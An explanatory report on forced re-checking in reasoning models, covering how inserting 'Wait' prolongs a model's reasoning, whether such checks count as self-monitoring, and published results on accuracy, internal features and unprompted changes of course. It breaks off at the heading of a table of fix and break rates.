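# Forced re-checking in language models and whether self-monitoring must be self-initiated

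## What is forced re-checking, and why does it bear on self-monitoring?

Forced re-checking is a way to make a language model go over its work again when it would otherwise have stopped. A language model is a program that continues text, and a reasoning model is one trained to write out its working before it answers. When the model ends its working, outside software can block the ending and add a word such as "Wait". The model then continues from that word, often by rechecking what it has just concluded, and sometimes reaches a better answer.

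Researchers adopted the technique as an easy way to improve accuracy with extra computation, but it also matters for how we describe these models. Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "let me check that" without being asked. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report that researchers associate such passages with metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. If a word inserted from outside produces much the same passages, one may wonder whether the checking was ever the model's own.

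### How a program makes a model continue

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The decoding program, ordinary software outside the model, uses those probabilities to select one token and adds it to the text. The model then takes the longer text as input, and the cycle repeats.

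In a reasoning model, this cycle produces both the working and the answer. A special token, the end-of-thinking marker, separates them. The model gives this marker a probability at every step, as it does any other token, and when the program selects it, the working ends and the answer begins. Because the program makes that selection, it can also interfere with it.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) named this interference "budget forcing" in *s1*. They fine-tuned an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models, then controlled the length of its reasoning from outside. To cut the reasoning short, their program appends the end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final Answer:", and the model gives the best answer it has. To prolong the reasoning, the program blocks the marker and can also append "Wait". Blocking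 amounts to setting the marker's probability to zero and rescaling the rest, so that every other token v gets probability P(v) / (1 − P(marker)). Appending "Wait" bypasses token selection, so the word goes into the text however improbable the model made it. They prolonged the reasoning two, four or six times in a run. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose and then levelled off, and blocking the marker too often could lead the model into repetitive loops.

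The model's next step depends on the preceding text, regardless of who wrote it. If "Wait" follows a given string of words, the probabilities for the next token are the same whether the program inserted the word or the model generated it. So a forced re-check, which something outside the model starts, need not continue differently from a self-started one, which the model begins in its own output with no inserted word or request at that point. But a self-started "Wait" tends to appear where the preceding working made it fairly probable, while an inserted one appears wherever the working was about to end.

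### Counting the r's in "raspberry"

Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate the technique by asking a model how many r's are in "raspberry", which has three. The model goes through the word letter by letter, keeping a running count. The first r takes the count to 1, where it stays until the seventh letter, another r, takes it to 2. The model then mistakenly gives the eighth letter as y, skipping the third r, and concludes that the word has two r's.

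At this point the model would have ended its reasoning, but the program blocks the end-of-thinking marker and writes "Wait". The model continues as if in mid-sentence, with a comma, and proposes to re-read the question carefully. It repeats the question, spells out the word with dashes between the letters (all nine this time), marks a first, second and third r, and counts 3. In its response, the model then says that the initial answer of 2 was incorrect, "due to a quick reading of the word", and gives 3.

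That explanation doesn't fit the working well. The first pass wasn't quick, since it listed the letters one at a time, though it left one out. The second pass, in the abridged form that Muennighoff and colleagues print, counts again from the beginning and gets a different number, without going back to the eighth letter to find the slip. One could call this checking the answer, or answering twice and preferring the later result. A single example, printed to show what the technique can do, won't settle which description is right.

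### Monitoring and control

In psychology, *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) set out a scheme for how people judge and manage their own memory, which Nelson and Narens restated in 1994. They split cognition into an object-level, where remembering and learning happen, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Two relations connect the levels, each defined by the direction in which information flows. In monitoring, the object-level informs the meta-level, which Nelson and Narens compare to listening to a telephone handset. In control, which they compare to speaking into the handset, the meta-level starts, continues or ends an action at the object-level.

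Control by itself brings back no information, so Nelson and Narens conclude that a system also needs a monitoring component, and that the two are logically independent. A mechanism can exert control without getting feedback, or it can be fully informed but unable to act. Their example of the second case is a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history.

The scheme has carried over to language models, and Liu and colleagues adopt it for their survey. They also complain that authors often say "metacognition" when they mean only that a model reflected on an output and revised it, which fits the psychological concept loosely at best. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem by examining, for each finding, what the system monitors, what the evidence for that monitoring is, and whether the result controls what the system does next.

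Those questions are easier to answer if we divide a re-check into four parts: a start, an evaluation of the earlier work, possibly a revision, and a stop. Evaluation belongs to monitoring, and the other three parts belong to control. A language model has no separate component that serves as its meta-level. The same network writes both the first count and the second, so the levels here are roles that different stretches of processing play. In the raspberry case, the decoding program started the re-check. Any evaluation happened in the model's continuation, as did the change from 2 to 3. The re-check stopped when the model produced the end-of-thinking marker again and the program left it in place.

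The program controls the model's reasoning but does not monitor it for errors. It inserts "Wait" when the reasoning is about to end before the required minimum length, and it would do the same after a correct count, so the word gives the model no information about the error. If anything detected a mistake, it was therefore the model. Anyone who denies that this was self-monitoring has to explain why it matters so much that the program prompted the check, given that the model did the evaluation.

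### The argument, and a missing premise

Self-monitoring, for present purposes, is a system's evaluation of its own ongoing processing, available to guide what it does next. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) works with a close relative of this definition, on which a representation of the system's own prior state evaluates a consequence of that state and guides later behaviour. Neither formula mentions who starts the evaluation. The worry about forced re-checking adds a clause on that point, the self-initiation condition, and then runs as follows:

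1. A check counts as self-monitoring only if the system that carries it out also starts it.
2. In a forced re-check, something outside the system starts the check.
3. So a forced re-check is not self-monitoring.
4. The re-checks that reasoning models begin unprompted look much like forced ones.
5. So it is doubtful whether those are self-monitoring either.

Premise 2 depends on the assumption that the decoding program lies outside the system, which is disputable because the model produces no text without one. If we grant that assumption, statement 3 follows from 1 and 2, but statement 5 still does not follow from 3 and 4.

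According to premise 1, the only thing wrong with a forced re-check is where it starts. An unprompted re-check starts somewhere else. Even if the two are alike from the second word onwards, that similarity can't show that they share a fault that lies entirely in the first word. Reaching 5 requires a further premise, and there are at least two candidates.

Unprompted re-checks may only seem to start from within, when some feature of the surrounding text sets them off. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) provides a little evidence for this. In its experiments, models continued from a stretch of reasoning that contained planted mistakes. Whether the reasoning model QwQ 32B Preview began its characteristic self-questioning depended on the style of the text it was continuing, so style was at least part of what triggered the re-checks. That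 doesn't by itself make the trigger external. People are more careful in an examination than in conversation, but we still consider the checking their own.

The other candidate is about evidence. Forced re-checking shows that fluent self-correcting prose can follow a word inserted blindly, so such prose is weak evidence that anything in the model had registered a problem before the word appeared. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* warns more generally that similar reports can make the underlying mechanisms appear similar. This argument seems the better route to something like statement 5, and it doesn't need the self-initiation condition. But it proves less, because a model that registered nothing before "Wait" may still find the error after it.

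### Three forms of the condition

Premise 1 is the strict form of the self-initiation condition, that a check counts only if the system starts it. The raspberry recount fails this condition. But the strict form should not require the system to start its checks deliberately. In their review *Metacognition in psychology*, Norman, Pfuhl and colleagues describe human metacognition as mostly automatic and involuntary, so requiring deliberate starts would exclude most of it. Being automatic therefore does not disqualify a "Wait" that the model generates from its own probabilities.

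A weaker version, the capacity form, requires only that the system be able to start some checks, not that it start the particular check in question. A forced re-check could meet this requirement, provided the same model starts re-checks of its own on other occasions. The raspberry example doesn't show whether it does, so one would have to look at those other occasions. If the capacity form replaces premise 1, statement 3 no longer follows.

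The regulation form requires the system to steer and stop the check, whoever began it. The raspberry recount meets this requirement fairly well. The program supplied one word, but the model's continuation re-read the question and spelled out "raspberry" again, and the program did not block the second ending. A run in which the program blocks six endings meets the requirement less well, because the program overrules the model's output six times on when to stop. Human experiments often split control in a similar way. Nelson and Narens describe one in which experimenters told students to study each item until they were sure of recalling it, leaving the students to decide when to stop. Under the regulation form, the students were monitoring themselves, but they did it badly, stopping much too early and later recalling only 49% of the items.

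All three forms are reconstructions. No known author defends the strict form for language models, though one may exist, and recent papers set other conditions for introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) requires, for introspection in a strong sense, that the report depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, and that it come from representations about the model's first-order, task-related representations. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal connection between the internal state and the model's report of it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires, among other things, that the report be accurate and that the model have registered the fact about itself before or while reporting it. A model could meet conditions like these when answering someone else's question.

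In psychology, Nelson and Narens come close to the strict form when they discuss memory search. They call a search self-directed when the person sets up the cues that begin it, for instance by running through the alphabet for a first letter. They assume the search is automatic from then on, so the self-direction lies in how it starts. But this is their account of self-directed search, and they don't make it a test of whether someone is monitoring.

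In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) come closest to defending the regulation form. They call an agent's oversight of its own learning intrinsic when the agent exercises it and extrinsic when a fixed, human-designed procedure does. In a footnote, they ask whether reflection is really the agent's own if a person programmed or instructed it to reflect. They answer that this depends on who makes the decisions during learning, since people set up every agent initially. The agent and its designers can also share control. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, tracks its own skills and plans what to learn next, but its designers fixed the procedure by which it learns.

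Liu and van der Schaar, however, are arguing about what agents need to keep improving across new tasks, not about what counts as self-monitoring. Their definition of metacognitive learning explicitly allows either the agent or an external mechanism to do the overseeing. Someone who wants to make the regulation form a condition on self-monitoring can use their test of who decides, but would have to argue separately that a check that fails the test isn't self-monitoring.

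## Does making a model check again improve its answers?

In published tests, forced re-checks sometimes raise accuracy, often make little difference and quite often lower it. The gains come mostly from problems with short, definite answers, such as competition mathematics, and from forcing the model to continue only a few times. Accuracy tends to fall when the model is repeatedly prevented from finishing, especially if the model is small. In translation, even a single forced "wait" usually makes the result slightly worse. These are net effects, because a re-check can correct some wrong answers and also change some right answers to wrong ones.

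### Two more problems out of thirty

The case for forcing began with results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Muennighoff and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model the 30 problems from the two 2024 exams. It solved 15 (50.0%) without forcing and 17 (56.7%) with it. The gains flattened out at six forced continuations.

A net gain of two problems is very weak evidence that forcing helps. Suppose forcing had no effect on balance, so that any answer it changed was as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. If the gain came from two corrected answers and no spoiled ones, chance alone would make both changes corrections one time in four. If it came from five corrected answers and three spoiled ones, the evidence would be even weaker.

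When Muennighoff and colleagues compared models trained on different sets of examples, a gap of 3.3 points on AIME had a 95% confidence interval from −13.3 to +20.0 points, or from four problems fewer to six more. Given uncertainty that wide, the rise from 15 to 17 is a reason to test forcing on more problems, but it doesn't establish that forcing helps or by how much.

### Which word the program inserts

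If "Wait" worked by telling the model to check, it should do better than a word that carries no such suggestion. Muennighoff and colleagues compared several strings, in each case twice blocking the model from ending its reasoning. "Wait" gave 53.3% on AIME, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no string at all gave 50.0%, the same as the model scored unforced. The difference is one problem (16 against 15), which is too small to justify choosing one word over another, let alone concluding that "Wait" makes a model check and "Hmm" does not.

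Their result on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, is stronger evidence. The unforced model solved 93.0% (465). When the program blocked the ending twice and inserted nothing, the model solved 90.2% (451). Chance doesn't easily explain a net loss of 14. Even if 30 answers had changed, 22 for the worse and 8 for the better, a split at least that unfavourable would occur less than 1% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely.

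So making a model continue can itself do harm. One possible reason is that when the ending is blocked, the program has to pick another token, and few of the others normally follow a finished solution. Adding "Wait" at least gives the model a familiar kind of text to continue. This is conjecture, but it would explain why adding a string might help even if the particular word doesn't matter much.

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) also varies the string, rotating through "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" to keep the model from endlessly repeating one phrase. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul ask whether other keywords also work, and whether forcing carries over to other model families and to non-reasoning models. They report that it helps in some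 cases but not in others, so the gain that Muennighoff and colleagues saw can't be assumed for a new model.

### Up to twenty forced restarts

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) reports much more precise scores, averaged over 128 runs per problem. It approximates the variance of an accuracy score as p(1 − p)/(Qk), where p is the accuracy, Q the number of problems and k the number of runs per problem. For a model that solves half of 30 problems, the standard deviation is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, with a single run and below 1 point with 128 runs.

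They used three "R1-distill" models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training smaller open models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Whenever a model finished early, the program cut its response at the first sign of finishing, added "Wait" and had it continue. The program stopped doing this once the model had used its budget of 32,000 tokens or been forced to continue 20 times. The tests were two years of AIME, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and LiveCodeBench, which checks whether a model's code works.

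| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, unforced → forced | 29.3 → 24.6 | 23.6 → 19.9 | 33.9 → 33.4 | 19.2 → 17.7 |
| 7B, unforced → forced | 54.4 → 50.1 | 40.5 → 35.1 | 50.7 → 47.8 | 37.9 → 36.6 |
| 14B, unforced → forced | 68.9 → 70.2 | 52.8 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.8 | 51.5 → 51.9 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Aghajohari and colleagues.*

Forced re-checking lowered all eight scores of the two smaller models, by as much as 5.4 points. The 14B model's scores changed little, falling 0.2 points on one test and rising by up to 1.3 on the others. Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that forcing isn't suitable for reasoning models of this family, which seems too strong for the largest of the three. Size probably explains the difference, since all three models learned from the same teacher, but three models are too few to be sure.

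The 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as the number of restarts grew and the average length of its working rose from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens.

One of their failed runs shows how a model can lose a right answer. A triangle ABC has sides AB = 5, BC = 9 and AC = 10, and a circle passes through its corners. The tangents at B and C meet at D, and the line AD crosses the circle again at P. The task is to write AP as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator to the denominator. The 1.5B model found AP = 100/13 and correctly answered 113. Before the program forced anything, the model had already written "Wait" on its own and remarked that the solution seemed straightforward.

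After the first forced restart, the model went over the calculation and confirmed its correct answer, 113. After the second, it restated the answer. After the third, it looked for a better method, arrived at 13/2 for a length, and noted that this conflicted with a value of about 5.07 from its earlier coordinates. It settled on 13/2 anyway and answered 15. In fact, 13/2 is the length of the line from A to the midpoint of BC, not the length of AP. Aghajohari and colleagues think that an outside nudge pushes models that already check themselves into second-guessing. This run is consistent with that explanation, but a single run can't establish it.

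### Why many re-checks go wrong

Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, tested two of the same models, the 1.5B and the 7B, and at first sight got the opposite result. They limited forced continuations to 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 50 or 100, or allowed as many as would fit in roughly 32,000 tokens. For each of five tests, they divided the forced accuracy by the unforced accuracy, then averaged the five ratios. Both models did best with a limit of two, where the average ratio was 1.069 for the 1.5B model and 1.090 for the 7B, relative gains of about 7% and 9%.

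The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Metel and colleagues ran each problem only once per setting and gave all five tests equal weight. AIME 2024, with its 30 problems, therefore counted as much as the larger sets. If a model solved nine of the 30 unforced, which is about the 1.5B model's average in the runs of Aghajohari and colleagues, three more solved problems would raise its AIME ratio to 12/9, or 1.33. The five-test average would then rise to about 1.067, even if nothing changed on the other four tests. Two forced continuations may still help slightly on the broader set of tasks. On AIME 2024 itself, the 128-run averages are more reliable, and they suggest that forcing lowers accuracy.

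The findings agree on long runs. Metel and colleagues found that their models, too, became unstable after many forced continuations, repeating themselves and becoming less accurate. They also summarise work by Zeng and colleagues (2025), who repeatedly inserted "Wait" or "Alternatively". Accuracy often fell, and at best it improved at first and then fluctuated.

Metel and colleagues suspect that earlier re-checks interfere with later ones. As re-checks pile up, they repeat and contradict one another, and the model attends to all of them when it writes the next one. Their method, Min-Seek, still forces the model to continue, but for each new re-check the model can attend only to the question, its first stretch of reasoning and the shortest re-check so far. With this change, accuracy no longer collapsed. At 100 forced continuations or more, the average ratio settled at 1.137 for the 1.5B model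 and stayed above 1.095 for the 7B.

That suggests the harm comes largely from the accumulated text, and less from having the model look again. But Min-Seek also selects the shortest re-check, and shorter reasoning is more often correct, so part of the improvement may come from the selection. Metel and colleagues did not separate the two effects, which they could have done, for example, by keeping a randomly chosen re-check instead.

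A model's training also affects how well it performs when forced to continue. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* reports on several versions of the distilled 7B model, each with different further training. One version held up better than the others at two, four and six forced continuations and dipped at eight. Another, trained with a method called STaR, declined throughout. These versions are the same size and share a starting point, so size can't fully explain which models benefit.

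### Translation

Re-checking suits mathematics because a second calculation can expose a mistake in the first, but a translation has no single right answer for a re-check to reach. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2026) forced eight open models of between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters to continue thinking by inserting "wait" when the end-of-thinking marker was the most probable next token. They did this at most once per translation, so loops from repeated forcing can't explain the outcome.

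The working got longer, often by 100 to 200 tokens, and the translations got slightly worse. Li and colleagues scored them with four automatic measures under two limits on length, and by their count, scores fell in 55 of 64 comparisons. The drops were small. Two of the measures are scores out of 100 from another language model, and no average on these moved by more than about 0.6 of a point. The other two, COMET and COMETKiwi, are programs that estimate translation quality, on which good systems here score around 0.7 to 0.8. On these, the Qwen3 models' scores fell more clearly, by up to about 0.03. No human judged the translations, so it's hard to say whether a reader would notice the difference.

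Li and colleagues conclude that a model's stopping point is a meaningful signal that it has deliberated enough. Their results fit that conclusion, but they also fit the more mundane explanation that an inserted "wait" adds noise wherever it appears. Inserting the word at other points in the model's reasoning, to see whether it does less damage there, would help distinguish the two.

Re-checking worked better when Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models their own finished translation and asked them to improve it. Models between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters usually produced a better version if they could reason for 500 or 1,000 tokens first. When they revised without reasoning, the new version was often no better than the draft, or worse. The smallest model's results were erratic, while the largest model improved its draft without reasoning and did no better with it.

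Someone outside the model starts this re-check too, so an outside start can't be what spoiled the forced translations. Unlike "wait", the request includes a complete draft and instructions for what to do with it. The comparison somewhat favors revision, however, because the models wrote the original drafts without any reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from letting them reason for the first time.

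### Other uses of the same computation

A forced re-check uses extra tokens, so a fair test should compare it with other uses of the same tokens. The usual alternative is to have the model solve the problem several times independently and take the most common answer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compares this method with prolonging models' reasoning through prompts such as "Wait" and "Think more". Accuracy under these prompts didn't keep rising as the reasoning got longer. With the same budget of 16,000 tokens, majority voting reached up to 22% higher accuracy.

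*The Sequential Edge* reports the opposite for five open models on three reasoning tests. With the same amount of computation, chains of reasoning that build on previous attempts beat independent ones in 95.6% of the configurations. The two findings may be compatible, because building on an earlier attempt is closer to revising a draft than to continuing from a single inserted word, and Li and colleagues found that revising and continuing can have opposite effects on the same family of models. If that explains the difference, a second look is worthwhile when the model has an earlier attempt to work on and a clear task, and inserting "Wait" is a poor way to prompt one.

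### Newer models and closed models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might respond differently. The most recent test appears to be by Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt. Then they removed the model's end-of-thinking marker and final answer, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times.

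With up to 64,000 tokens available, forced re-checking with "Wait" changed accuracy on AIME by 0.0 points. It raised accuracy by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench, using roughly 2,600 to 2,700 extra tokens. Before the additional training, the model solved about 30 percentage points more of the AIME problems at the same token limit, so there was plenty of room for improvement on AIME.

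When the limit was 4,000 tokens, forcing lowered accuracy by 36.1 points on AIME and 51.0 on GPQA-Diamond, probably because the program had deleted a finished answer and the model then ran out of tokens before it could write another. Zavidnyi and colleagues report the same pattern for two other small models, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. Their training is unusual, though, and models trained without such a tight limit may respond better.

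No published test seems to cover the largest closed models of late 2026. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers release the parameters so that anyone can run them and control how they generate text. Many companies offer their models only through an interface that doesn't let outsiders block tokens or insert text into the model's reasoning. A user can still ask such a model to check its answer, but by then it has already stopped and replied.

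Li and colleagues couldn't insert "wait" into the working of Grok-3-Mini, a closed model from xAI, so they could only set its reasoning effort to low or high. Switching from low to high changed its average translation score by −0.064 on one 100-point scale and +0.033 on the other. Even a larger difference would have provided little evidence about forced re-checks, because researchers can't tell from an effort setting where the model would have stopped or what it would have written if forced to continue.

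## How do forced re-checks compare with those a model starts itself?

In the largest study to look at both, answers in which a model changed course unprompted were usually less accurate than the rest, while a prompted second attempt made a small model considerably better at mathematics. This doesn't show that forced re-checks are better, because a model may change course mainly when its work has already gone wrong. The researchers could compare each prompted attempt with the one before it, but they couldn't see how the unprompted cases would have ended if the model hadn't changed course.

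### What precedes a self-started "Wait"

To find out what makes a model write "Wait" unprompted, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They break these down into features, patterns of activation that tend to occur with something recognisable in the text. Then they add a feature to the activations or subtract it, which is called steering, and see how the text changes.

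Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for features that make "wait" more or less probable. They used an 8-billion-parameter R1-distill model, built on Meta's Llama, and extracted 32,768 features from one of its middle layers. At a point just before a "wait", let M be the total probability that the model gives to "wait" and its spelling variants as the next token. The contribution of feature j is

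mⱼ = M − M(with feature j set to zero),

so a positive value means that the feature promotes the word. They estimated this contribution for every feature, averaged over 620 stretches of reasoning, and kept the 50 strongest promoters and the 50 strongest suppressors.

The promoters were mostly active where the model backtracked. Amplifying them often made it write "wait" over and over, and subtracting them made the word disappear. The suppressors had more varied effects. Amplifying one sent the model back to its initial approach, another made it express uncertainty, and a third made it recall a series of irrelevant things. All these continuations came from a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. In that example, the model wrote its own "Wait" after it had already found a correct answer, 2, 19 and 79, and it went on to confirm that every solution must include 2.

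Troitskii and colleagues also steered the model on 100 problems from MATH-500, of which it had solved 81 without steering. It solved 84, 81 and 79 when they amplified three of the suppressors, one at a time, and 61 when they amplified one of the promoters. They began amplifying the promoter during the first 100 tokens, whether or not the model had made a mistake there, so in this respect the test resembles forcing. The result shows that amplifying such a feature at an arbitrary moment can change the reasoning and do harm. They didn't compare the feature's activity in correct and faulty reasoning, which would be necessary to learn whether mistakes normally activate it.

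In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that, in the same model, the state leading to a re-check arises earlier than the word. They subtracted the average activation over all positions from the average at positions shortly before the model backtracked. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made it backtrack more. This worked best when they measured the direction 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

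They then measured the direction in the base model, the Llama model that DeepSeek had trained into the reasoning model. The two directions were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74), and the base model's direction also made the reasoning model backtrack. Neither direction made the base model backtrack, so training seems to have taught the model to respond to a state it could already represent. The direction also doesn't simply raise the probability of "wait", which suggests that it represents something more abstract.

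When Ward and colleagues used the direction as a detector, it was active in much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it and sometimes didn't backtrack when it was present. The direction would be good evidence of self-monitoring if it represented "there is an error here", but they suspect that it is one of several heuristics that start a re-check. Adding random noise to the activations also increased the share of "Wait" in the output, while the text stayed coherent. Noise carries no information about any particular error, though it may have disturbed the reasoning enough to give the model something to correct.

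More recent work comes closer to finding an internal state that signals a problem. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, went off topic, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject. One group of features was active throughout the off-topic stretch and began to fade as the correction approached. A second group showed little activity at first, became more active as the correction approached and peaked shortly after it began.

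We would expect this if the first group detected a problem and the second carried out the response. But all 146 episodes ended in a successful correction, so they don't show whether the first group is just as active when the model drifts off topic and never corrects itself. If it is, its activity may only reflect the unusual content. Drifting off topic is also a much more obvious error than a slip in algebra.

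A model that writes "wait" on its own isn't always responding to a problem. *Oops, Wait* (2026) classifies each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the probability of the answer jumps. A "wait" before the jump tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning. After the jump, the model has usually reached its solution and is double-checking or restating it, much as in the primes example.

A model can also fail to report trouble when asked about it at every step. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four openly available models state their confidence after each step of a mathematics problem, and used another model to find the first mistake in each faulty solution. At that step, the models' average confidence that the work was on track still ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more in 8.7% of cases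 for one model and in under 2% for the others. However, these were not reasoning models, and a model's stated confidence need not match the information in its activations. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Troitskii and colleagues, could predict from a reasoning model's activations whether its intermediate answers were right. Activations may therefore contain information about errors, but no one seems to have shown that this information causes a model to write "Wait".

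### Changes of course in a million attempts

Even without a reliable way to tell what triggers a re-check, researchers can study how attempts turn out when a model reconsiders unprompted. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) did this on a very large scale in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained three open models by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, and saved copies at regular stages during training. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, worked on cryptic crossword clues, the 500 math problems in MATH-500, and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way on a crowded grid. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, were given only the math problems.

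Each model attempted each problem eight times at every stage and at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the decoding program picks tokens. The small model made 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems (500 problems × 20 stages × 4 temperatures × 8 attempts), and the total across models and tasks exceeds a million.

The researchers counted a "shift" only when two conditions were met. A program first had to find a cue in the model's working, such as "wait", "hold on" or "this fails because". GPT-4o then had to judge that the model had materially revised its approach after the cue, for example by rejecting an earlier idea or changing method. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. On 20 test items, GPT-4o agreed well with the majority of human annotators (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although the annotators agreed only moderately with one another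 (κ = 0.42).

Shifts turned up in 6.31% of attempts. In most settings, those attempts were less accurate than the rest.

| Model and task | Attempts with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
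| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5 | 65.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0 | 54.3 | 20.4 |

*Per cent, from d'Aliberti and Ribeiro. They ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as a comparison, without training them.*

The separate rows are more informative than the totals. The small model's pooled accuracy is 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without, but most of that gap reflects which task the shifts came from. Based on the counts behind the table, about 83% of its shifts were in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved. Mathematics is the fairer test, and the gap there is still wide.

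It is also unclear how far the models started these shifts themselves. No one prompted the shifts when they occurred, but the mathematics prompt had told the models to repeat their steps if they spotted an error and to verify the result at the end. The crossword prompt even gave the model a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" to use when a check failed.

The prompt also included a worked example, "Shoe liner at home on fish (6)", in which a first attempt fails and a second arrives at INSOLE. In a test output for the same clue, printed by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, the model goes down a "wrong path", re-evaluates and reaches INSOLE in almost the same words as the prompt, so that shift was mostly copying. If such copying were common, it might explain why crosswords are the only task where shifts went with higher accuracy. When the researchers compared attempts at the same clue, the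 advantage shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also defined a stricter event, the "Aha!" moment. A problem at a given stage of training qualifies if earlier versions of the model nearly always failed it and rarely shifted, and if attempts with a shift now do better than attempts overall. Their conference poster reports that between 0.45% and 2.80% of the small model's combinations of problem and stage met this definition at a temperature of 0.7, depending on how much earlier success and shifting they allowed. The positive cases also rest on little evidence. In many of the printed examples, only one attempt in eight contained a shift, and it was also the only correct one.

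One of those examples does show a model responding to a visible fault. While working out an angle in a hexagon, it got an impossible value, −40°, wrote that an angle in the circle should be positive, and gave the correct answer, 40. In the printed extract, however, it only changed the sign and didn't find the mistake that had made the value negative.

### The forced second pass

In the other half of the study, the researchers let a model finish its answer, then queried it again with the same settings and an added prompt: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Unlike budget forcing, this produces two complete answers for each attempt, one before the re-check and one after, and the researchers scored both.

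In mathematics, the small model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% over 320,000 pairs. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. On crosswords, it corrected 5,380 answers and made 5,004 wrong, for a gain of 0.45 points. The Rush Hour scores stayed close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.97 points in mathematics on a subset of the attempts, and Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.19.

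The published descriptions don't state whether the model could see its first answer during the second pass. The paper describes querying the model again with the cue appended, and the poster describes generating once, appending a cue and generating again. According to the paper's appendix, only the added sentence varied between the passes, which suggests that the model didn't see its first answer. However, "reconsider" makes little sense without an earlier answer to reconsider. If the first answer was missing, the second pass was a new attempt with a different prompt, and calling it a re-check is misleading.

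The experiment also had no neutral second pass using the same procedure with an uninformative sentence or none. If the second pass started from scratch, running it again wouldn't raise average accuracy, because both runs would have the same chance of success. The gain would then have to come from the added words, whose second half resembles a phrase researchers have long used to elicit step-by-step reasoning. If the second pass included the first answer, the gain might come from having that answer in the prompt, from the additional reasoning or from the suggestion that something was wrong. A neutral pass would help separate these effects.

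### When fixing outweighs breaking

The fix and break rates below, which this report calculated from the paired results, explain why the same cue helps one model and harms another. At 32.21% accuracy, the small model's first pass gave about 103,100 right answers and 216,900 wrong ones. The second pass fixed 50,574 of the wrong answers, or 23.3%, and broke 23,500 of the right ones, or 22.8%. A wrong answer was therefore hardly more likely to be fixed than a right answer was to be broken. Accuracy rose because the first pass had given about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

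In general, let p be the accuracy before the re-check, a the fix rate and b the break rate. The right answers afterwards are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

accuracy after = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Subtracting p gives the change, a − p(a + b). This is positive only when p is below a/(a + b), the break-even point. For the small model in mathematics, the break-even point is 0.233/(0.233 + 0.228), or about 51%.

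| Model and task | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
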